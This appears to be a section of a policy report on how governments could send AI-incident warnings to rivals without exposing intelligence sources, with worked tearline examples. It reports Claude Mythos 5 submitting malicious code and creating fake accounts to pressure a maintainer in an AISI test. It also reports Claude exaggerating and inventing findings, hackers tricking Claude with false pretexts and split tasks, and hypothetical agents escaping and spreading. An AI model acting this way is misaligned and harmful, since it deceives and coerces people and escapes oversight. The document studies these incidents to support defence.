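The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, points out that companies would alter the responses without telling the user. Because the agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, the suspected distillers could read this advice too. The agencies had written that the distillers already tested the answers they received for signs of countermeasures, so the advice gave them good reason to test more carefully.

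The warning signs were less revealing. The agencies mentioned new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic, but their summary gave no thresholds. Providers can set their own limits, and a distiller who reads the advisory doesn't learn how far it can go before someone notices. Agencies can't make exact addresses and hashes vague in this way.

The companies may also receive better evidence in private, so gaps in a public advisory don't show how much the companies know. According to ASIS International, the White House planned in April 2026 to share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at industrial-scale distillation.

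### How China answered

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the allegations false on 9 September, credited China's progress to self-reliance and asked for more cooperation on AI. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that she had not addressed the claims about individual companies, and that the companies were not known to have addressed them either. The companies' silence is weak evidence, because a company that disputed one item on the list might have to reveal what it really trained its models on.

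China's Ministry of Commerce gave a longer reply in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). A spokesperson said the allegations had no basis in fact or law. The spokesperson argued that distillation was a normal practice and that American companies' own reports showed they had distilled Chinese models extensively. The ministry offered to discuss the subject in the two governments' planned dialogue but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

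The ministry's claim that distillation is normal had some support in the United States. According to Caixin Global, the head of Nvidia published a letter in July, also signed by Meta and Microsoft, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data acquisition. But this does not address the accusation that the six companies disguised their identities. The ministry came closer to addressing it by objecting to American firms' "unfair terms", such as geographic restrictions, and so disputing whether the companies should have had to obey the rules.

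DeepSeek had said earlier that V3 used data collected from the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That statement does not rule out accidental use, and it does not cover Anthropic's or Google's models.

The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) made the sharpest criticism of the evidence in *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击*, complaining that all the figures came from the American side and that no independent source could verify them. 刘 also compared the description of resellers and backup routes to a technical manual for getting around restrictions. The first complaint is fair for a reader in Beijing, although an American provider could check the description against its own logs. The second applies to every public advisory detailed enough to help defenders recognise a technique.

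The three agencies had combined a warning with an accusation. A provider could act on the warning by checking its accounts, whoever was behind them. The public text was much less useful to a government considering sanctions, which would need to know who was responsible.

### Anthropic's report on an AI-run espionage campaign

A private company can face the same choice about how much evidence to publish. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002.

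The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

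Anthropic banned the accounts over the next ten days, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It published the report in November, about two months after detecting the campaign. The people most directly at risk could therefore receive a private warning well before the report came out.

*Anthropic's AI Attack Story* complains that Anthropic's report gave defenders no hashes, domains, IP addresses, sample commands or log extracts. Security firms such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike usually publish pages of such material, which other companies can load into their detection software. The complaint is accurate about the hashes, domains and IP addresses. Anthropic also named no victims and gave no evidence for linking the group to the Chinese state.

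Some of the missing indicators would have had limited use. The hackers relied mostly on free tools that legitimate security testers also use, so hashes of those tools would have set off many false alarms. But Anthropic also described servers that received signals from successful attacks, and their addresses could have helped other organisations find out whether they had been targets. The hackers may have abandoned those servers by November, though a company can still search old logs for the addresses.

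The report partly answers the complaint, because Anthropic wrote that it had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations. These recipients may have received the indicators that the public did not. This would have protected the victims, but outside experts still could not verify the 80 to 90 percent figure or the attribution. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it recommended AI for cyber defence in the same report. However, it admitted that hackers had tricked its product, and that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which made the campaign less impressive.

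Anthropic could disclose that it had seen the campaign in its own customers' activity, since its users know that the company can monitor its service. It did have reason to protect how it distinguishes an attack from ordinary use. It wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack" had eventually triggered detection, but did not say how many requests that took. Even so, later attackers could infer that they should work more slowly or divide their requests among more accounts.

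## How would a government learn of an AI incident, and what would a warning expose?

A government that hears of an AI incident from a developer can warn others without exposing a spy or a wiretap, as Anthropic could when it published its report on the espionage campaign. If the government instead learned of the incident by reading a foreign company's messages, a warning containing the same facts could reveal that it has access to them.

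### The channel agreed in September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted the AI discussion as part of the two countries' trade consultations. President Trump and President Xi approved the channel later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

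The American and Chinese governments announced their communication channel in nearly identical words. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the administration promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using its preferred name for AI, super intelligence. The Chinese State Council's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI incidents". The difference may be only vocabulary, but an official deciding whether the agreement covered a faulty hospital scheduling program would find it easier to say yes under the Chinese text.

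Bessent described the plan again in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public document specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

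Chinese negotiators apparently knew this. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes people involved in the talks as saying that time had been short in September and that the specifics would have to wait until November. It says the two sides still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

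Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). But Trump also spoke against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the November round of the dialogue. As of early December, neither government appears to have published triggers, staffing or a format for alerts. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

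Staffing has caused trouble before. At the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration. The choice of staff also affects how many people see a warning, which matters to a sender with a source to protect. A diplomat who cannot judge a technical message has to show it to someone who can, and probably to several people.

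### A channel for technical facts only

Earlier in 2026, before the September agreement, Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sketched a possible design for such a channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They call their recommendations provisional. They argue that the existing lines between the two capitals are too slow and too easily caught up in politics. One military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two aircraft near Hainan in 2001.

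Karson and Koh would have civilian agencies run the new channel. The US State Department could lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test leading developers' models before release. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Participation would be voluntary, and officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the channel worked when they needed it.

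The two researchers define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would carry only factual, technical information about such events. They exclude attribution (saying who was responsible), the exchange of intelligence, and wider disputes about AI governance. If an incident is clearly one state's attack on another, they want the governments to deal with it outside the channel.

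Under these limits, a sender would not have to prove anyone's guilt, which often requires the most sensitive evidence in a report. If no message ever mentions a source, leaving one out would not suggest a spy, as it would if senders normally explained how they knew things. Karson and Koh also suggest a standard notification template. Fixed fields give a hurried drafter fewer chances to add a revealing detail, although a surprisingly full field can also be revealing.

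However, a technical fact can come from a spy. "An AI agent has escaped from a test system at a company in Shanghai" is factual and technical, and it blames nobody. But if only the company's engineers know about the escape, Beijing could infer from the warning that Washington has a source among them or is reading their messages. The proposed limits cover only a message's contents, so they cannot prevent such inferences.

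It is also unclear whether the ban on intelligence exchange would cover every fact a government learned secretly. If so, officials could not use the channel for the warnings that are hardest to send by other means. If not, they would have to sanitize those facts and get permission to release them, as they would for any other foreign recipient.

The ban on attribution could also cause problems. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's concern in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side might misread a technical event as an attack. Suppose an American AI agent escaped and began to damage Chinese networks. Washington could best calm Beijing by saying that the escape was an accident and that no American agency had sent the agent, but that is a statement about who was responsible. A sensible version of the rule would let a government speak about its own role.

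### Whose system has failed?

According to EconoTimes, Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The September texts would also cover an American warning about a Chinese model, which would expose different things than a government's warning about its own country's models.

When the United States warns China about an American model, Beijing has no reason to wonder how Washington found out, because the developer probably reported the problem. But the warning may expose a weakness that Chinese hackers could use before the developer fixes it, or reveal a capability Beijing did not know was possible. It may also embarrass the company and the US government. The sender is therefore tempted mainly to say too little or to wait until the problem is fixed, and the recipient has to consider what the sender has left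 out.

A warning to China about a Chinese model causes Washington little embarrassment and may even be satisfying to send. But China will first ask how the Americans knew, and American agencies generally need special approval to give a country intelligence about itself. China can check such a warning more easily than any other kind, though, because the evidence is on computers within its reach.

Some incidents fit neither description. A company may release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. If a copy of a Chinese model causes damage from a server in Brazil, the United States can learn about it without collecting intelligence inside China.

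### What developers report

Developers see a lot that nobody else does, including how their models behave during training and what customers ask the models to do. State laws require them to report some of it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will give large developers 72 hours. SB 53 shortens its limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report may have to pass through a state office before anyone in Washington can warn another country.

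Developers also report incidents voluntarily. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI disclosed this itself and reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The disclosure exposed mainly OpenAI's own mistake, because the service's operators could have found the access in their own logs. They might not have been able to tell from the logs alone that it came from an AI model in training.

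A warning based on a developer's report can reveal trade secrets or how the developer monitors its service. If companies believe that what they tell the U.S. government will reach the Chinese government, they may keep their voluntary reports short or stop making them. A government that wants developers to keep reporting has to protect their information with some of the care it gives to a foreign partner's, even when nothing in the report is classified.

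Developers cannot see everything either. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe criteria for deciding which incidents one country should raise with others, which their research team tested in 2026 on real incidents. The first two criteria are filters: AI must have helped cause the incident, and the incident must fall within scope, which rules out military uses. Three kinds of event then trigger an alert at once, before anyone has confirmed harm:

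- a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has stolen a model's weights;
- a developer has lost control of a model.

For anything else, officials ask whether the incident is part of a larger pattern and rate the harm on a five-level scale. If the harm is below the threshold, they consider whether countries must cooperate to stop it spreading and whether irreversible effects cross a border. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a risk other developers may share.

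The immediate triggers matter because a developer that discovers its weights were stolen usually can't see what the thieves do with them. If the rules require confirmed harm, the theft may not be reportable until it is too late to intervene. Gomez and Machado also found legal thresholds hard to apply under time pressure. Their example is the EU AI Act's test of whether an incident infringes obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", which is hard to determine overnight.

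An early trigger also makes a warning more revealing. On the day of a theft, only the thief, the developer and perhaps its government may know about it, so a warning from any other country would show that that country was watching one of them.

### A government test that went wrong

Governments also learn about AI systems by testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute published an unusually open account of one test in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In July, it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

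The maintainer could see the code and the accounts but had no obvious way to tell that a model in a British government test was behind them. Publishing exposed the institute's own part in the incident and something of how it tests models. The institute also reported that, when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

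The institute could be this open partly because it had no secret access to protect. The United States has also ordered a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and a warning based on one of those tests might reveal which abilities American agencies look for or how they measure them. The account was published three months after the event, so it doesn't show how quickly the institute could have warned another government.

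The incident also shows why Washington and Beijing need to agree on what should trigger a notification. It would probably qualify as a near miss under Gomez and Machado's criteria, since other developers' models might behave the same way. But it would probably not justify an urgent notification under Karson and Koh's definition, because it did not call for a large-scale response, though officials could mention it in a routine exchange.

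### What outsiders can see

Network defenders learn of an incident when an AI system reaches the computers they protect. The victim, its security firm and its internet provider may all have records, so a warning from a government seldom points to one source. It can still reveal which networks the government monitors and how little unusual activity attracts its attention. A government can easily explain how it learned of an attack on American hospitals, but a similar warning describing traffic between two hospitals in Shanghai will make Chinese officials ask who was monitoring it.

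Warnings based on open research expose the least. Anyone can download a model with published weights, test it and report a dangerous flaw, and outside researchers can test many closed models through the services that developers sell. A government that warns another about a published finding reveals little more than that its officials read the paper. A warning also reveals little if government scientists found the flaw with an ordinary account, because others could have found it the same way. But outside researchers can't see a company's unreleased models, or an agent that runs only on its internal network.

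Sometimes neither developers nor ordinary defenders notice an AI incident. In the stress test, state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only national intelligence services and investigative journalists detected them. Gomez and Machado conclude that an incident framework needs agreed links with the institutions that already look for such campaigns. The test does not show how common such cases are, and it could hardly have included incidents that remain secret.

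How a warning can be written depends heavily on whether the journalists or the intelligence service found the campaign. A government can cite a newspaper investigation to anyone. If the government relies on its own intelligence, the state behind the campaign may learn, directly or from the country that received the warning, that it has a leak. Karson and Koh's channel would probably not carry the warning in either case, because they leave hostile acts by states to other mechanisms.

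### Espionage against a foreign developer

A government that spies on a foreign developer to learn about its models may discover an accident that perhaps only a handful of engineers and managers could have known about. If a Chinese company had not reported such an accident to its own government, Chinese officials would first learn of it from a US warning. They would ask the company what had happened and then who had talked. The warning might therefore expose both the American source and the company's concealment.

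Innocent engineers could suffer from that investigation, as the German embassy staff in Washington might have in 1917. An engineer who had argued for reporting the accident would be an especially plausible suspect.

Regularly warning Beijing about accidents at Chinese companies could expose the overall reach of American collection as well as individual sources. Chinese officials could compare the warnings with the accidents they already knew about. If there were ten serious accidents in a year and Washington mentioned only the four at two particular companies, Beijing would have a good idea of where American collection was strong and where it was weak. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the United States might also have kept quiet about some accidents on purpose.

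### The same incident on four days

The number of possible witnesses usually grows as an incident spreads. Gomez and Machado recommend working out who can observe each stage, to find incidents that nobody would report in time. A drafter can use the same exercise to see what a warning would reveal. Suppose the agent in Shanghai behaves as follows.

| Day | What the agent does | Who could know | What an American warning would suggest |
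|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Escapes from its test system | A dozen employees | A spy or an intercept inside the company |
| Tuesday | Rents servers in Singapore | Also the server company | Access to the server company, or a tip from it |
| Wednesday | Enters hospital networks in Shanghai | Also the hospitals and their security firms | Surveillance of Chinese hospitals, or a tip from a security firm |
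| Thursday | Tries to enter hospitals in Ohio | Also the American hospitals | Ordinary network defence in the United States |

By Thursday, American officials could describe what the agent did in Ohio without exposing anything they learned on Monday. But a warning would do the most good on Monday, when the company could still switch off the agent before it reached a hospital. Even on Thursday, a warning would be safe only if it included nothing beyond what the Ohio hospitals could have seen. If it named the test system or gave the time of the escape, Chinese investigators could again narrow their search to the dozen employees.

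## Which techniques would work for AI incident warnings?

A government that learns of an AI incident through secret intelligence and wants to warn a rival should usually look for the same facts in a less sensitive source and send those. For example, a cloud company's logs may record the same events that a spy reported. A tearline written in advance lets the government send the facts quickly. Most other techniques help with one part of the problem, and the government should rule out only invented cover stories.

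No government has published a test of these techniques on AI incidents. The judgments in the table are therefore inferences from military, terrorism and cyber cases, except those marked with a dagger (†), which follow from written American rules. A substitute source can support the whole warning, while a cover source only gives a plausible explanation for how the sender knew.

| Technique | Source protection | Usefulness | Speed | Credibility | For an ally? | For a rival? |
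|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tearline written in advance | Good, if it omits what few people knew | High | Minutes | Depends on the sender's record | Yes | Yes |
| Generalisation | Partial | Falls with each cut | Minutes | Lower | Seldom needed | Yes, with other techniques |
| Paraphrase | Hides only the wording | High | Minutes | Unchanged | Yes | Yes, but never alone |
| Substitute open source | High | High, if it contains the key fact | Hours, if one exists | High, because the recipient can check it | Yes | Best choice |
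| Real cover source | Good, until someone questions it | High | Hours | Fairly high | Seldom needed | With care |
| Invented cover source | Good, until someone checks it | High | Minutes | High, then none | No | No |
| Delay | Improves as more people notice the incident | Falls | Slow | Improves | Seldom needed | For slow incidents |
| Releasability marking | Some, if the recipient obeys it | Unchanged | Minutes, if the originator has already approved release† | Unchanged | Yes | Almost worthless |
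| Downgrading | None by itself | Higher, because more people may read it | Depends on the originator† | Unchanged | Yes | Yes, after sanitization |
| Emergency release | None by itself, so the sender must still sanitize† | High | Immediate† | Unchanged | Yes | Yes, for harm expected within 24 hours† |

Markings, downgrading and emergency release can't protect a spy if a sentence in the text exposes them. A drafter can give an ally exact facts with conditions attached, but when the recipient is a rival, the wording itself has to protect the source.

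### An agent loose in four countries

Suppose American intelligence is secretly reading the internal messages of Heron, an invented AI developer in Hangzhou. On 3 March an analyst writes this report:

> TOP SECRET//SI//ORCON/NOFORN
>
> 1. Two Heron engineers said in messages intercepted at 09:00 today that an experimental AI agent had escaped from a test on the evening of 2 March.
> 2. Nine people at Heron know. They have not told the Chinese government.
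> 3. The agent is running in about 340 cloud accounts in China, Japan, Germany and Brazil, and the number doubles every ten hours.
> 4. All the copies contact a server at 198.51.100.23.
> 5. Cancelling an account's access keys stops the copy in that account.
> 6. We consider it likely that the agent will disrupt hospitals within two days. We have moderate confidence, because we rely on the engineers' estimate.

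Access keys are the credentials that let software use a cloud account. An hour later, the United States sends Japan this version:

> SECRET//REL TO USA, JPN
>
> An AI agent has escaped its developer's control and is running in several hundred cloud accounts, some of them in Japan. The number doubles about every ten hours. The copies contact a server at 198.51.100.23. Please have cloud companies search for connections to this address since 2 March and cancel the access keys of any account that made one. You may give them the address and this advice, but not the origin of either. We judge with moderate confidence that the agent is likely to disrupt hospitals within two days.

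| Classified line | What the drafter did | What Japan could still infer | What Japan can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intercept and escape | Cut the intercept, the engineers and the test, but kept the escape and its date | The sender knows how and when the trouble began | Search only recent logs |
| 2. Nine people | Cut it | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Number and countries | Rounded the number and named only Japan | Somebody can count copies across several companies, which points to the developer | See that tomorrow may be too late |
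| 4. Server | Kept it | Little, since victims' logs contain it | Find the affected accounts |
| 5. Access keys | Turned it into an instruction | Somebody has already tried this | Stop each copy |
| 6. Forecast | Kept the judgment and cut the reason | The evidence may be thin | Alert hospitals |

Japanese officials may well conclude that the United States has a source close to the developer. The United States can accept that, because Japan has little reason to expose the source and can check the address itself within hours. The originator must declassify the address and the advice before cloud companies can receive them.

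### The version for China

At 13:00 a Japanese cloud company finds the address in its logs and confirms that cancelling the keys works. Tokyo agrees that Washington may cite the discovery. An hour later, American officials send Beijing this:

> A Japanese cloud company has found an AI agent running in customers' accounts without permission, and the number of affected accounts is growing quickly. Copies of the agent contact a server at 198.51.100.23. Other countries, including China, may have affected accounts. Please have your cloud companies search for connections to this address today and cancel the access keys of any account that made one. We are asking American AI developers whether they recognise the agent. Please ask developers in China the same question. Our engineers will take your call at any hour.

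| Classified line | What the drafter did | What Beijing could still infer | What Beijing can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intercept and escape | Replaced it with the Japanese discovery | It may wonder why Washington is writing instead of Tokyo | Call the company and check |
| 2. Nine people | Cut it, but asked for a survey of developers | Washington may suspect a Chinese developer | Give Heron a reason to come forward |
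| 3. Number and countries | Kept only the growth that the company saw | Nothing secret | See that the matter is urgent |
| 4. Server | Kept it, because it is in the company's logs | Who rented the server, if it can trace the address | Find the copies and perhaps Heron |
| 5. Access keys | Kept it, because the company has tested it | Nothing secret | Stop each copy |
| 6. Forecast | Cut it and wrote "today" | Nothing secret | Judge the danger for itself |

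The drafter can't soften line 6 to "possible", because the original says "likely" and American rules require the two texts to agree. Keeping "likely" would suggest that Washington has evidence beyond the logs, so it is safer to leave the forecast out. American officials must also actually ask their own developers about the agent, or the message will contain a lie.

This protection slows the response. At 14:00 the agent is in about 480 accounts, up from 340 when the analyst wrote the report. Beijing also has to find Heron, the company whose engineers may know how to stop every copy at once. An immediate warning that named Heron would have saved those hours, but Chinese investigators would have learned from it that one of nine people had talked or that somebody was reading their messages.

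The search in Japan may also reveal that the government received a tip. If an employee later says that the government supplied the address, Chinese officials will ask who told the Japanese. Japanese officials could reduce this risk by asking companies to check all unexplained new activity and including the address in a longer list of items to check.

### The public version

> A cloud company has found an AI agent running in customers' accounts without permission. Check your records for connections to 198.51.100.23. If you find one, cancel the account's access keys and call your cloud company. Hospitals should make sure they can work without cloud services. We will update this notice by 18:00 tomorrow.

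The first sentence leaves out Japan because readers can act without knowing where the company is. The address and the advice on keys are the same as in the other versions, so anyone comparing them will find no contradiction. The sentence about hospitals gives the forecast as an instruction, as the *Corvina* drafter did with the bribed watchman. It omits "for the next two days" because the Heron engineers would recognise their own estimate.

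Readers can still infer that the authorities fear for hospitals in particular. If the agent has internet access, it may also be able to read the notice and move to another server. The United States should therefore publish only after the largest cloud companies have blocked the address.

### If an American developer had reported it

Now suppose the agent belongs to Kestrel, an invented American developer, which calls the government at 09:00. Washington can send Beijing almost everything:

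> An experimental AI agent built by Kestrel, an American company, escaped from a test at 21:00 on 2 March. It is running in about 340 cloud accounts in the United States, China, Japan and Brazil, and the number doubles every ten hours. The copies contact a server at 198.51.100.23. Cancel the access keys of any account that contacts it. The escape was an accident, and no American agency directed the agent. Kestrel's engineers will take your call at any hour.

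The drafter leaves out the agent's design, the weakness that let it escape and the names of Kestrel's customers. These cuts protect trade secrets and withhold details that hackers could use, and the recipient loses little by them. Beijing can infer that Kestrel has built an agent capable of this, but it would soon have learned that anyway. The message is also easier to believe than the one about Heron, because it embarrasses the sender. Officials should get Kestrel's permission in advance to name it, since asking on the day could take longer than writing the warning.

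*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a domestic route for similar reports. Developers and other finders would tell a government coordinator when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the public heard. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers often report a software flaw privately so that the manufacturer can fix it. It concerns dangerous abilities more than accidents, but the same office could keep a version of each report ready to send abroad.

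### When nobody else has seen the agent

The Heron warning works because a Japanese company finds the address. On the first evening there might be no victim to find it. No wording could then hide that the warning came from inside Heron, so the sender would have to either expose the source or withhold the warning.

American policy leaves that choice open even when lives are at stake. Agencies may waive their duty to warn intended victims if a warning "would unduly endanger" sources or methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015). An agent that spreads by accident may have no intended victim, so the duty might not apply. Officials could decide beforehand how much harm would justify losing a source. Otherwise the agency that runs the source, which has the most to lose, will have the most influence over the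 decision.

Routine exchanges offer a partial solution. NIST's slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish continuous information sharing from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority. If the two governments already exchanged a weekly list of suspicious addresses, Washington could add Heron's server to a list of 200 without saying why. Beijing would have many possible explanations for each entry, but it might also give Heron's server no special attention.

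China is also both the recipient and the country under observation, so the version for Beijing uses evidence from Japan. Its only claim about China is that accounts there "may" be affected, which anyone could guess from the logs of an agent that spreads between accounts. ODNI also tells agencies to protect the safety and reputations of people connected with their intelligence activities. A drafter should consider the Heron engineers too, even though they never agreed to help anyone.

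### When 24 hours is too long

At the rate in the example, the agent would reach about 1,800 accounts in 24 hours, the usual deadline for an urgent tearline, making the problem five times as large. ODNI lets the requester set a shorter deadline for imminent threats, but that doesn't help if nobody is on duty. ODNI requires agencies to say whether their emergency release contacts work around the clock, but doesn't require that they do.

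Preparation can save most of this time. Officials could write a warning template now, with spaces for what is happening, what to search for, how to stop it and whom to call. The Director of National Intelligence could approve in advance which of these details an agency may send to Beijing. During an incident, the drafter would fill in the spaces and a second officer would check them against earlier warnings. If this took half an hour, the agent would reach only about a dozen more accounts.

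*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that systems for sharing information about AI threats put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society helped set its priorities, and information sharing ranked second in importance. The experts were thinking mainly of American companies and agencies, which can correct a hasty message more easily than two rivals can. An AI incident warning to Beijing should therefore give the time of the next update and list the facts that are still uncertain.

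The two governments would also need to practise. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two countries' talks about military encounters at sea. Officials could use the meetings to agree on a blank form and send each other test messages.

### Addresses that nobody can reword

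The server's address is the most useful line in every version, and a drafter can't make it vaguer. A sender also can't hide it by publishing a hash, which is meant to be recognisable only to someone who already has the address in a log. The common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer could hash them all within hours.

Instead, the sender can limit who receives the address. A few cloud companies run a very large share of the world's accounts and can search their systems without telling their customers. If they find the address, the sender has a substitute source. If they don't, the sender has exposed it to only a few people. Smaller companies stay unprotected in the meantime, and any employee who runs the search could leak the address.

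### What one false story could cost

Washington could have told Beijing that a Brazilian university had discovered the agent, which would have saved four hours without naming a secret source. But Chinese engineers would have wanted the data and probably called the university to get it. If the university had never heard of the agent, Beijing would have had reason to doubt the address too, and might have left the accounts running while it investigated.

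A lie does more harm in a new channel because the recipient has few earlier warnings to weigh against it. Chinese officials already have reason to suspect American motives, and if they learned that one warning had cited an invented university, they could dismiss a genuine discovery in the next. American officials should also apply ODNI's consistency rule for sanitized texts to the diplomatic conversation around a warning.

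They can do this by refusing to explain how they learned of any incident, including harmless ones. The Kestrel message follows this rule by naming the developer without saying who reported the escape. The Heron message cites the Japanese company as evidence Beijing can check. If Beijing asks whether Washington first heard about the incident that way, officials should give the usual refusal. The message still encourages Beijing to assume, wrongly, that it did. If Beijing later discovers the truth, it may feel misled, even though the message contains no false statements.

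### What safety institutes and developers could share

Government institutes that test AI models hold much of the information that would make warnings easier to understand. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the information that the British and American institutes might share with an international network of similar bodies.

| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
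|---|---|
| Share by default | Definitions of an AI incident, testing standards, testing software |
| Decide case by case | Test results after a model's release, detailed testing methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do |
| Do not share with the whole network by default | Test results before release, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr asks whether a leak would help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security, and whether the information belongs to a company. If detailed test methods were shared, for example, an outsider could learn how to bring out the dangerous behaviour the tests look for. Thurnherr accepts that less detailed cyber incident reports might be suitable for the network, and trusted allies might receive more.

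These questions are not enough for information from espionage. Line 3 of the Heron report contains no trade secret and would not help anyone build a better model, but releasing it would expose the source. An institute that receives secret intelligence also has to ask how many people could have known each fact. Asking this would also help protect an engineer who reports an accident against an employer's wishes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine examples from safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of reporters as one of the main choices in designing a reporting system.

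*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that joint research could improve a rival's models, reveal secrets or let the rival plant a hidden weakness in shared software. It finds common protocols and verification methods the most suitable subjects for cooperation. Both could help with warnings. For example, if the two governments agree on how to describe an escaped agent, neither has to reveal how its own models work.

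Bucknall and colleagues also describe an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The advice to cancel access keys has the same advantage, because a recipient can use it to stop the agent without learning how it was built.

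### Can a language model draft the tearline?

A language model could write all the versions of the Heron warning in a minute or two. The closest published tests use reports about hacking. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 people who write such reports, and 17 had trouble keeping sensitive information out. Only three used language models for the work.

The researchers then added an invented victim's names, addresses and other details to real incident reports and asked three models to remove them. The final test used four reports containing 92 identifying details. The models had to tell the victim's computers from the attacker's, because defenders have little use for a report with the attacker's server removed.

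| Model | Told to protect privacy: details missed | Harmless items removed | Told to keep the report useful: details missed | Harmless items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 92 | 1 | 8 of 92 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 92 | 50 | 10 of 92 | 21 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 of 92 | 11 | 3 of 92 | 12 |

The reports also contained ten phrases describing the victim's industry, size or region. The models removed seven to ten of them when the instructions favoured privacy, but only one to five when they favoured usefulness. Some internal addresses both identified the victim and showed the attacker's route, so neither keeping nor removing them was right for every reader. Vasan and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit policy on which details to keep. A tearline drafter would have to write separate policies for Japan and China.

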